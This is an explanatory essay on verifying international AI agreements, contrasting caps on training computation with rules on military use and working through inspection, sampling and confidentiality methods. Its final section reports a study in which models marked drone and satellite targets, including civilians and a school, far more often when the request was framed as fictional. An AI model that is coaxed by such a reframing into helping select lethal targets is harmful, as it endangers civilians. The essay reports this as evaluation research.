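# Verifying AI development versus verifying AI use

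## Rules on building AI and rules on using it

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) can limit how states build AI systems or how they use them. The rule "No training run above 10^25 FLOP" limits building. A training run is the long calculation that produces an AI model, and a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, so the rule caps the amount of arithmetic used to produce any one model. The rule "No AI system may select and attack people without human approval" limits use. It applies to armed forces when they carry out an attack and does not restrict what developers build.

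A development rule, such as the cap on training, governs how developers may make a model. A use rule, such as the one on human approval, governs what people may do with a finished model, who may run it, or how much control humans must keep over it. States seldom want to accept either kind of rule unless they can find out whether their rivals comply. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which the parties to an agreement assess each other's compliance. The party showing that it complies is called the Prover, and the party checking is called the Verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes these terms from computer security. In a treaty between two rivals, each state is both a Prover and a Verifier.

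### What an inspector would have to see

To check the cap on training, an inspector has to learn how many advanced AI chips the Prover owns and how long they have worked on the same model. Most of the evidence is large and physical, since chips in the numbers needed usually sit in data centres that draw a great deal of power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that computing hardware, unlike data or algorithms, is countable and hard to copy, and that a single company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The inspector also has to rule out hidden data centres, which is harder. But the inspector doesn't need to know what the model is for, because a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP breaks the rule whether the model will translate novels or plan air raids.

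The same inspector could not tell from examining an armed drone whether its user follows a rule that a person must approve each attack. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that a "smart" weapon can look much like a "dumb" one of the same kind, because the sensors may be visible but the algorithm is not. If the Prover also discloses the software, the inspector learns what the drone could do on the day of the visit, but the Prover can install different software the next day. Even a permanent guarantee about the software would not be enough, because the rule is about whether a person approved each actual attack before the weapon fired. The explosion looks the same from a distance either way, so the inspector would need records of real attacks, including who gave which order and when.

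Armed forces have good reasons to keep such records to themselves. Information that proves compliance may also expose military weaknesses, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. Lamberth and Scharre take this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who regard it as an important obstacle to arms control in general. Harack and colleagues recall that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared they would reveal how his security apparatus worked. The trade-off is weaker where rivals can see the relevant facts anyway. The naval treaties of the early twentieth century needed no inspectors because governments thought it impossible to hide a fleet under construction. The trade-off also affects the cap on training, since the location and capacity of a data centre can be sensitive, but a chip count helps an enemy far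 less than a drone's targeting software does.

Both rules are prohibitions, so proving compliance means proving that something has not happened, which is harder than proving that it has. This problem can be partly solved for the cap on training. The number of chips is finite, so the more of them the Prover can account for, the fewer remain for a secret training run. Harack and colleagues make this argument for any input with a known and finite quantity. Decisions to attack have no such known limit, so an army that documents human approval for a thousand attacks has not shown that it carried out no others without approval.

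### From training to the act of use

For example, a model that interprets images and text could end up on a military drone.

A company first trains the model. It chooses the model's structure and data, then runs thousands of chips for weeks or months to repeatedly adjust the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run, copy and modify the model. If the company keeps good files, it also has a training transcript, a record of the data, settings and intermediate weights that a Verifier can use to check the run. The cap of 10^25 FLOP applies at this stage, but the rule on human approval does not, because nobody has yet connected the model to a weapon and the company may not plan to.

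The next stage is adaptation, which means changing an existing model to suit a new task. Engineers may fine-tune the model, which means training it further, for instance on aerial photographs of armoured vehicles. They may distil it, using its outputs to train another model, usually a smaller one that fits on a drone's own computer. Or they may leave the weights unchanged and connect the model to tools and data such as maps and camera feeds. An army that has never done a large training run can start at this stage with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.

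Whether a development rule still applies during adaptation depends on which computation the rule counts. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, most estimates of training computation cover only the final run of pre-training, the main phase in which a model acquires its general knowledge. They omit trial runs and later fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act counts all computation used to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning. This often makes little difference, since fine-tuning takes far less computation than pre-training. Most firms that adapt a model also face light duties in the EU. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a firm that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. The indicative test, summarised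 in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation.

The adapted model can then be installed in a particular device, here the drone, which is called pairing. It can instead be hosted, meaning it stays on servers in a data centre and analysts or commanders send it requests. Neither step involves training, so a cap on training computation no longer applies. A use rule could apply, for example by allowing only approved models in weapons.

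Inference is running a trained model to get outputs. The drone's camera supplies an image, and the model returns a person's position and an estimate of how likely that person is to be armed. Inference alone doesn't break the rule on human approval, because the same output could go to an officer for a decision, to a rescue team, or straight to the trigger. People keep or break the rule only when they use the output, as when an operator confirms the target or the software fires without waiting.

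Harack and colleagues conclude from such cases that a rule requiring a model to behave differently in different contexts cannot be written as a rule on how developers create the model. Their example is computer security, where a request to find a software flaw may come from a defender or a criminal and the model cannot tell which. They allow that rules on development might enforce such distinctions if future models are sophisticated enough and people understand them well enough, but they call this speculative.

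That is a serious difficulty for anyone hoping to control warfare through training limits, though not a decisive one. Harack and colleagues put most of their effort into the early stages. They argue that agreements about the roots of power, such as coal and steel, tend to hold better than agreements about power itself, such as tanks. Strict control at one stage can also shrink the problem at the next. If nobody has trained a model with some dangerous ability, no army can misuse it, and inspectors don't have to check drones for it.

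### How much computing the cap allows

The amount of computation in a training run follows a simple rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters, or weights, are the model's adjustable numbers. Tokens are the fragments of words, or of other data, that the model processes. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out a correction.

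PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces an example of the formula from the Commission's guidelines. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than a hundredth of the cap. A model with 100 billion parameters would reach 10^25 FLOP after roughly 17 trillion tokens.

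To turn this into something an inspector can count, assume that one chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second:

10^25 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds

100 days = 8.64 × 10^6 seconds

2.5 × 10^10 ÷ 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2,900 chips

So the cap corresponds to about 2,900 chips working for 100 days, or 29,000 chips working for ten. The assumed speed is realistic. In another of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chip yield 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 4.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Newer chips are faster, so fewer would be needed.

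A run of this size is what Baker and colleagues call "large-scale" AI, meaning the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. They deliberately limit their study to that scale because checking smaller uses would require more precise and more intrusive methods, reaching down to consumer hardware.

Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 500-token answer from the 100-billion-parameter model takes about 10^14 FLOP, or a quarter of a second on one chip at the assumed speed. Training the model took a hundred billion times as much computation. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that popular services answer enough requests for their total inference compute to exceed the compute used in training. But whether someone has broken a rule on use may depend on a single answer, and an inspector who can detect 2,900 busy chips cannot detect a quarter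 of a second of work on one of them by the same means.

The figure of 10^25 FLOP is a compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, meaning an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. A general-purpose model above it is not banned but is presumed to carry "systemic risk", which brings further duties, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* explains. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on pre-training computation as a proxy, on the ground that AI safety is too poorly understood for states to negotiate directly over which systems are safe. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with some means of updating it. Research it cites found that better algorithms provide a gain equivalent to doubling the computing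 budget every nine months. At that pace, a developer could in three years match today's 10^25 FLOP model with a sixteenth of the computation, or about 180 of the same chips for 100 days. An inspector could still count the computation correctly, but the count would be a weaker guide to what the model can do.

### What Verifiers can check now and in five years

Harack and colleagues rate how well states could verify several possible agreements today, and how well they could after five years of serious effort.

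| Example agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limitations | Yes, with political limitations |
| Pool resources toward an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data-centre computations | No | Yes |
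| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The last two rows matter most for the battlefield. In mid-2025, weapons rules were rated slightly easier to verify ("very limited") than data-centre rules ("no"). Data-centre rules could become verifiable, but only with investment in hardware and secure facilities, whereas secrecy would still make weapons rules hard to verify.

The "Yes" is a forecast about systems that nobody had built, but Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers could spread a training run over many sites and that algorithms would improve fast. Harack (2026) still argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make governance credible without forcing states or firms to give up their secrets. Other experts are less sure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that estimates for checks that rely on special hardware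 ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

The two rows also don't exactly match the distinction between building AI and using it. "Data-centre computations" include inference, so an army's use of a planning model hosted on its own servers falls partly under the more optimistic rating. Harack and colleagues nonetheless consider deployment generally harder to regulate than development, partly because regulating it would expose more private and military information.

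Political attention has gone largely to rules on building AI. In a July 2026 open letter, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development (quoted by tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*). If such an effort succeeded, and states could prove to each other that nobody had exceeded an agreed training limit, would that make up for weak checks on use?

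Rules on building AI could limit the military abilities that worry states if those abilities depend on very large training runs. They could do little if armies can get the same abilities by adapting existing models. Baker and colleagues' list of rules that states might verify includes restricting frontier models specialised for military purposes, perhaps by limiting weapons data in training, but they warn that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications.

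## How a limit on training can be checked

To check a cap on training, a Verifier must confirm that the Prover used its declared computing as claimed and that the Prover has no other large amount of computing at work. Baker and colleagues build their framework on these two checks. If every declared use obeys the rule and no large use is undeclared, then every large use obeys the rule.

A Prover can break the limit in four ways. It can make a false declaration, or it can truthfully declare a forbidden run, such as one of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and hope that nobody checks the total against the limit. It can also do undeclared work, either in a data centre that the Verifier knows about or in one that it doesn't. A Prover who means to cheat will choose the way least likely to be detected, so the Verifier's overall chance of catching it is roughly the chance of detecting that one. Perfect records from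 every known data centre are of little use if the Prover can easily hide another one. A Prover could also split a violation, doing half of it under false declarations and half in secret, so Baker and colleagues suggest that each check use a lower limit than the agreement does, for instance half.

The declarations would include weights, training data and code, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. In the framework, the Verifier does not need to see them directly. Its tests could run in a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have secured and that releases only the results.

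### Six sources of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each layer, if fully built, should cover both jobs by itself, so a Prover would have to get past all six. Three layers rely on equipment and three on people.

The most direct evidence would come from the AI chips. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could then sign a certificate for every job, recording which code and data produced which model. Some chips already have versions of the necessary features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot with Anthropic to run safety tests confidentially. But these features would have to withstand a government with unlimited physical access to its own chips, and their security record is poor. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's security technologies. Engineers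 usually can't repair a hardware flaw once the chip has left the factory, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100 chips would cost $120 billion. Researchers also lack a reliable way to find a model's weights and data in a chip's memory when the Prover has tried to disguise them.

A network tap is a separate device that copies some of the data passing between chips or servers. The Verifier compares this traffic with what the declared job should produce. Technicians could add taps to existing data centres, but some of the most revealing traffic runs over links that manufacturers package together with the chips, so tapping it would require redesigning cutting-edge hardware. A tap is useless if the Prover encrypts the traffic and withholds the key. Nobody has a complete method for showing, from the traffic alone, that a cluster did the declared work and nothing else.

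Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as power use and temperature. They can show how long the chips were busy, which the Verifier compares with the time that the declared work should have taken. Suppose that the Prover declares one run of 10^25 FLOP, on chips with a theoretical top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. Developers commonly achieve about half the top speed in training, so the declared run explains

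10^25 FLOP ÷ (5 × 10^14 FLOP per second) = 2 × 10^10 chip-seconds ≈ 5.6 million chip-hours

If the meters show 8 million chip-hours, then 2.4 million are unexplained, enough for a secret run of about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. But an honest Prover whose chips ran at 35% of their top speed would produce almost the same reading. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest Provers run their chips more efficiently and checking whether power use over time fits the declared job. The sensors would need tamper-proof housings, and researchers would need better models of how much power each kind of work should draw.

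The other three layers depend on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. A whistleblower programme would give such people a safe way to report a violation. Because a Prover could watch its employees' computers, Baker and colleagues propose that many employees regularly visit an office that the Verifier controls, so that a visit alone doesn't identify anyone as a whistleblower. The Verifier can also interview staff without needing a willing informant, by asking a narrow set of agreed questions and looking for inconsistent answers.

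National intelligence agencies can use spies, intercepted communications and hacking to look for violations without the Prover's cooperation. There is a precedent in nuclear inspections, where intelligence agencies voluntarily give international inspectors tips about possible secret facilities and the inspectors then investigate the sites (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023).

These human sources need little new technology, and states could use them at short notice. It is unclear how well they would work, because a government might confine a violation to a few loyal and closely watched people. A violation will require fewer people as AI takes over more of AI development.

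Human sources matter most for hidden data centres, where nobody can install a tap or a sensor. The main technical alternative is to track the chips. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make the chips needed for efficient training, so an international body could register each chip at the factory and record its owners until it is scrapped. Registration would miss chips already sold, and governments may be unable to locate many of those.

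### Re-running part of the training

To learn what the chips were doing, and not just how long they were busy, the Verifier needs the training transcript and a way to check whether it is genuine. Shavit (2023) proposed enforcing rules on training this way in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model). Shavit adapted the idea from "proof of learning", a method Jia and colleagues published in 2021 so that developers could prove they had trained a model themselves.

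The simplest test would be to repeat the whole run, but that would cost as much as the original. Shavit proposes repeating small parts of it, chosen so that the Prover can't prepare for them. With the safeguards that Shavit suggests, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Before training, the Prover fixes the settings, the training data and the random seed that generates the starting weights. It gives the Verifier a hash of them. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. It doesn't reveal the file, and nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash, so the Prover keeps its secrets but can't change its story later.
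2. During training, the Prover regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a full copy of the weights at that moment. Software built into each chip also pauses the work at random times and logs a hash of the weights in the chip's memory. If the times were predictable, the Prover could swap in other weights just beforehand.
3. The Verifier picks chips at random, reads their logs and looks for signs of tampering. For every logged hash, the Prover has to produce a matching transcript, again in hashed form.
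4. The Verifier now picks some segments of the transcript. A segment is the stretch of training between one checkpoint and the next.
5. In the trusted cluster, the Prover supplies the checkpoints and data for those segments. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the training from the first checkpoint and compares the result with the second.
6. If the segments pass, the cluster works out from the transcript whether the run obeyed the rule, for example by adding up its FLOP, and releases the answer.

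The comparison in step 5 has to allow for some error. Two honest repetitions of the same training drift apart slightly because of noise in the hardware. If W is the declared checkpoint and W′ the repeated one, the segment passes when

‖W − W′‖ < ε

where ‖W − W′‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights and ε is the tolerance. If the Verifier sets ε too low, it will accuse honest Provers. If it sets ε too high, it gives dishonest ones room to alter the training.

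In some reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data as it goes, so the Prover can't commit to the data beforehand, as Step 1 also requires. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the commitment to such cases.

No one has proved that a Prover can't fake a transcript. Researchers found ways to fool the original proof of learning, and Shavit's problem is harder, because a state may be willing to spend more on a forgery than the training itself cost. Baker and colleagues list further tests that would make forgery more difficult. The Verifier can check that the starting weights and the order of the data are random. It can also check each checkpoint for traces of the data the model was most recently trained on, which models tend to memorise for a while. These tests come largely from a 2023 paper by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, and experience with them is limited. The Prover must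 commit to its transcript without knowing every test it will face, which gives the Verifier an advantage.

### What sampling catches

Suppose that the Verifier checks each logged segment with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, and that a false segment always fails. If the violation is spread over 300 segments, the chance of catching it is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If it is confined to a single segment, the chance is 1%.

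How much this matters depends on the size of a segment. If a run of 10^25 FLOP has 10,000 equal segments, then 300 of them make up 3% of the training, and the Verifier would probably notice a change that large. But one segment, at 10^21 FLOP, is still enough to fine-tune a model with 100 billion parameters on about 1.7 billion tokens. So sampling is a good way to check whether a huge run was broadly what the Prover claimed, but a poor way to find a small amount of specialised training within it.

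The 95% chance of detection also depends on how reliably the test catches a false segment. If a false segment fails only half the time when the cluster repeats it, the chance of detection falls to 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78%. And if a forger combines parts of different genuine runs, nearly every segment will pass, because the only false ones are at the joins. To address this, Baker and colleagues propose running some tests that need little computation on every segment and repeating only a sample of segments, since repetition needs much more.

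When there are very many records, the number checked is a more useful measure than the percentage checked. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the example of a Prover who misreports 0.1% of its records. A random sample of 3,200 records finds at least one false record about 96% of the time, whether there are a million records or a billion.

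Shavit uses similar reasoning to work out how many chips to inspect. Take a Prover with 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, and a forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP that lasts 30 days. Even at top speed the run needs about 3,900 chips, or 3.9% of the total. If a chip logs its weights once every ten days on average, there is a 95% chance that it does so at least once during the run. A chip picked at random therefore has a 3.67% chance of holding evidence. For a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip, the Verifier has to inspect n chips, where

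1 − (1 − 0.0367)^n = 0.9

n ≈ 62

That is 62 chips a month out of 100,000. Strictly, the run has to continue for another 10^25 FLOP after crossing the limit, because weights logged before it crossed could belong to a permitted run. For ten million faster chips worldwide, Shavit calculated 232,000 inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

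So the number of inspectors is not the main obstacle. But the calculation depends on the Verifier having a complete list of chips and a secure log on each chip, and neither exists yet.

### Tests and designs in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have made more progress on re-running training. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) trained language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters while a program took a fingerprint of the weights at every update and replayed 1% of the updates. Secretly changing only a few weights changes the fingerprint. Keeping the fingerprint intact requires changing so many weights that a replay is likely to reveal the change. The system almost always detected added, removed or substituted training data when there was enough of it to affect the model's behaviour. In the main tests, training took at most 19% longer than usual.

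This is encouraging, because earlier methods were either much slower or missed added data, but it is still far from what a treaty would need. Liu and Sharma wanted to help researchers trust each other's results, and they measured the method's overhead on two chips. For that measurement, they trained their largest model on 100 million tokens, which takes about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly eight million times less than the cap. Their practical version also assumes that the trainer can't forge or alter a sealed program running on the trainer's own machine. That assumption may be good enough for a public leaderboard, but a state with skilled hackers would certainly try to tamper with the program.

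Storage is another practical problem, since each checkpoint of a large model may take terabytes and the Prover would have to keep thousands of them. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a way to reduce this storage. At the end of each epoch (normally one pass through the training data), the trainer combines the hashes of all the checkpoints into one hash and records it on a shared ledger. A random number that becomes available only afterwards, such as one taken from the ledger's next entry, determines which segments to check. The trainer keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest.

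Cryptographers are working on a way to check training without re-running any of it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the Verifier that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that the trainer carried out every update correctly on the data it had committed to. Such proofs would be ideal for checking a cap, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls proving training substantially harder than proving inference. One system that Liu and Sharma cite needs just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and a 100-billion-parameter model is 10,000 times larger.

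Some proofs take less computation, but they don't show the Verifier how many FLOP went into training a model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), for instance, describes how a developer can prove that a hidden model achieves a claimed result on a given set of texts.

Work on network taps is at the design stage. Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would sit on every data connection between a data centre and the outside world, hash everything that passes, and let an auditor later demand the original data behind any hash. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device should make it very difficult for the Prover to get a secretly trained model out unnoticed, though it would not stop the Prover from running the secret job inside. The design does not cover finding hidden data centres, guarding the building or replaying the computations.

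### How long it would take, and for what scale

Harack and colleagues rated data-centre rules as verifiable after five years of serious effort, and they also write that states could verify such rules "within a few years". In one version of their plan, states would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a data centre that both sides have verified, where tests could run on secret data.

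The effort so far has been modest. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for tamper-resistant monitoring hardware, and a further $2–10 million expected from a programme announced in 2025. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* says technical demonstrations are still in their infancy for lack of talent, funding and coordination. After a demonstration, governments would still need to let expert hackers attack the equipment and then manufacture it in quantity. Governments have mostly not started paying for this work, so "a few years" is best read as the time needed once they do.

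Even the finished system would only be able to check jobs that use thousands of chips for months, because smaller jobs can fall within the margins of error of sampling and physical measurements. Shavit leaves out small training runs and the fine-tuning of existing models, and accepts that once somebody has trained a forbidden model, others can copy its weights undetected and run it on consumer hardware. Since better chips and algorithms will keep weakening any fixed limit, Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

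### Can a state prove compliance without giving away secrets?

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the inspections mattered, but they could also be used for spying. The treaty the two countries signed later that year didn't ban underground tests.

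Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, thinks that AI agreements could fail in a similar way. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines a deal requiring the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size. To check compliance, each side needs data about the other's chips. But even a series of brief compliance reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of chip failures may reveal how reliable a country's computing is. The other side can store the data and analyse it years later with better AI. So a cautious government restricts what it hands over, which leaves its rival unsure whether it is complying. Politicians who dislike the agreement cite this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which expose more secrets. Better monitoring technology may make an agreement harder to reach because it also improves spying.

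This argument describes well how negotiations could go wrong, but it applies less to checks that keep the evidence confidential. In the basic approach, described in a Lawfare article, one party runs an agreed program on its own private data, and the other can be certain that the right program ran on the right data but sees only the result. The trusted cluster and the zero-knowledge proof are two ways of doing this. The answer "below the limit" takes up a single bit, compared with about 200 gigabytes for the weights of a 100-billion-parameter model. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, the Verifier receives only hashes, and an optical splitter gives the Prover its own copy of everything sent, so the Prover can check that nothing else gets out.

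If the trusted cluster is secure, confidential checking also allows a higher chance of detection without the Prover revealing anything more, so Daley's loop need not start at this point. In the sampling example, raising the chance of detection from 95% to 99% means re-running about 1.5% of the segments instead of 1%, which takes the Prover more computing time.

The loop can still start elsewhere, because the Verifier has to know roughly how many chips there are and where, and a proof about a training run can't hide that. Daley accepts that a zero-knowledge proof can limit what the proof itself reveals, but not what an intelligence agency can work out by combining the result with satellite images and data on hiring and power use. Daley proposes measuring what each checking method leaks, including over repeated checks, limiting how long the Verifier keeps the data, and having both sides test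 the methods together before their negotiating positions become fixed. Daley thinks these steps would slow the loop but not stop it.

The Verifier also needs to discover a forbidden run quickly. Finding it after the Prover has finished and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning, so Daley wants checks during training, with penalties agreed in advance.

Hidden data centres remain the hardest case for confidential checking because a trusted cluster can test only the records that a Prover brings to it. A government that suspects its rival of running an undeclared data centre has to ask for access, and the rival may have good reasons to refuse even if the site contains no AI chips.

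## Why records of training do not show how a model is used

Suppose that all these checks work. The Verifier has a genuine training transcript for every large model and knows exactly how the Prover made each one. The transcripts still won't reveal whether the Prover follows a use rule. The argument has three steps:

1. A use rule allows some uses of a model and forbids others.
2. The training record is complete before those uses occur.
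3. Two states can therefore hold identical records while one complies and the other does not.

So no check of the record alone can tell the two states apart.

A record made beforehand can sometimes settle what happens later, as when the plans of a ship without guns show that it will never fire one. So the fact that training comes before use is not enough to establish that training records don't show how a model is used. The argument also assumes that the same model can be put to both allowed and forbidden uses. If a model can't do what the rule forbids, tests on the model may well show that.

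Where the same model can do both, better checking does not help. Every check takes the record as its input, so identical records lead to the same verdict or, if the check involves random sampling, to the same chance of an alarm:

P(alarm | violation) = P(alarm | compliance)

A Verifier who put the chance of a violation at 30% before the check should still put it at 30% afterwards, whatever the result. Re-running every segment of the training instead of 1% of them would not change that estimate, because the record of every segment is accurate.

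### Two models, each with two uses

Two armies could hold the same language model under a treaty that forbids using AI to find or rank targets. In one army, a logistics officer gives the model reports from supply depots and asks for a one-page summary. In the other, an intelligence officer gives it reports on enemy positions and asks which to attack first. Both officers rely on the model's general ability to read many documents and pick out what matters. Only the second army breaks the treaty, but the two training transcripts are identical.

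An inspector who could read both officers' requests would probably notice the difference, but might not. Suppose each officer submits a list of depots, identified only by code numbers, and asks which losses would disrupt fuel supplies most. One officer wants to know which of the army's own depots to guard, while the other has listed the enemy's. The requests and answers could be identical, as in Harack and colleagues' example of a defender and a criminal looking for the same software flaw.

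The second example is a vision model that counts vehicles in aerial photographs. One state's transport ministry uses the counts to plan new roads. Another state's army runs the same model on drone images and uses the vehicles' positions to direct artillery at a convoy. Again the training records match, and only the army violates the treaty. The Verifier might not even have these records, since Shavit's scheme leaves out small models, such as vision models for autonomous terrorist drones.

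Shavit also observes that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for criminal misuse, and that the two differ at most in their code and data. But a difference in the data could be a useful clue to the model's purpose.

### Does the training data give the purpose away?

A developer who trains a vision model on a million labelled photographs of tanks probably intends it for military use. According to Shavit, monitoring could establish several properties of a training run besides its size, including the kind of data used and how well the finished model performs on chosen tests. The records of civilian and military developers will therefore often differ, and those differences are evidence of intended use.

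Baker and colleagues list a restriction on military frontier models among their rules. Checking it would rely on training records, since states might write it as a limit on weapons data. But a model that counts vehicles is a narrow application, and they warn that small-scale AI, rather than a frontier model, may often be enough for those.

Even for a large model, the Verifier could enforce such a rule only roughly. Baker and colleagues think their methods could enforce a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little computing. For a 100-billion-parameter model trained up to the cap, the unchecked 10% would be about 1.7 trillion tokens, a thousand times as many as in the single segment of specialised training that sampling was likely to miss.

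A developer may not need weapons data. Harack and colleagues discuss bans on data that could help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and warn that widely known science might be enough for a model to produce dangerous insights. Widely known information is probably also enough for ranking fuel depots, which takes some geography, some arithmetic and a general understanding of how armies move supplies.

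Weapons data does not always point to a forbidden use either. An army could use a tank detector to avoid firing on its own tanks, and arms inspectors could use one to count tanks that a treaty limits. States could give up these uses and ban the data altogether. That might be a sensible rule, and a Verifier could partly check it for large models. But it would govern only how models are developed, so a state could fully obey it and still let a general-purpose model choose targets without human approval.

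A large quantity of weapons data in a training run is good evidence of military interest, but its absence is weak evidence that the army won't use the model.

### Models that keep learning after release

Some training records keep growing while the model is in use, because in online learning developers keep updating a model after its release, perhaps very often. An air-defence unit, for example, might retrain its model every night on the previous day's engagements. An inspector would learn a lot from that training record, which would include images of what the unit fired at and possibly whether an operator had confirmed each target.

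But the army decides what goes into the updates. It could run two copies of the model, let one learn from routine supply work, and turn off learning in the copy that picks targets. Its training record would then match that of an army that used the model only for supplies. Even if the army hid nothing, the record would end at the last update and couldn't show how the unit used the model afterward.

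Online learning is therefore an exception, but a cheating state can easily avoid it. The updates are also hard to check, because small changes to a model take relatively little computing power. Harack and colleagues consider such changes nearly impossible to govern fully once the weights have spread widely.

### Can developers train a model to refuse?

Developers already train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. If a model reliably refused to help with forbidden attacks, its training would restrict its use, and two states with identical training records would both have a model they could not use for those attacks. Shavit suggests a development rule along these lines that would require developers to add safety training to any model that would pose a severe risk of accidents without it. Having already built the safer version, they might prefer to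 use it.

*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, examines how firmly today's models refuse. The researchers used three settings and, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026), tested 14 models from eight developers.

For the drone setting, the researchers built a three-dimensional computer scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine. It contained soldiers and armoured vehicles as well as civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances. They saved images from almost 200 camera positions and asked the models to mark targets.

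In the survey setting, a model received a long series of drone images and reported whether people were visible. Each time it reported people, a simulated strike followed, and the model then received an image of the aftermath. In one version, the model also chose where the drone went next. In one run of the survey, GPT-6 Astra worked through all 30 locations and received 20 images of the aftermath.

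The satellite setting used real images of Minab in Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex. An American strike on the school in February 2026 killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. During the war, the US military reportedly used Anthropic's Claude for targeting as part of its Maven system.

About half of the models identified targets when first asked, and almost all did once the researchers presented the task as fictional (Terrill 2026, *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*). The table gives drone results from Wilkins (2026, *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers*) and Minab results from EconoTimes.

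| What the model did | Model | Plain request | Task presented as fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked at least one target in drone images | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 82% |
| Marked at least one target in drone images | GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 92% |
| Marked the school in Minab | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| Marked the school in Minab | GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |
| Marked the school in Minab | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |
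| Marked the school in Minab | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |

The Minab percentages come from 32 trials in each condition, so the difference for Claude Opus 5.5 is one trial. For GPT-6 Astra, the change from none to 28% is nine trials. The drone figures count any marked target, including soldiers and armoured vehicles, so they do not measure how often models targeted civilians. But Vals AI found that models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated.

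The study measured only whether models would take part. The researchers did not test accuracy, compliance with the law of armed conflict or performance in real military work. They also did not ask the models to decide on strikes, which models typically refuse to do. EconoTimes reports that general-purpose models were impractical for live targeting at the time because they were too slow and too demanding for a drone's own computer.

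The comparison between the last two columns matters most for verification. GPT-6 Astra marked targets 6% of the time in one and 92% of the time in the other. The model and its training record were the same in both, and only the user's account of the task changed. A model usually has no independent way to check that account, and an army that intends to break a treaty will readily give a false one.

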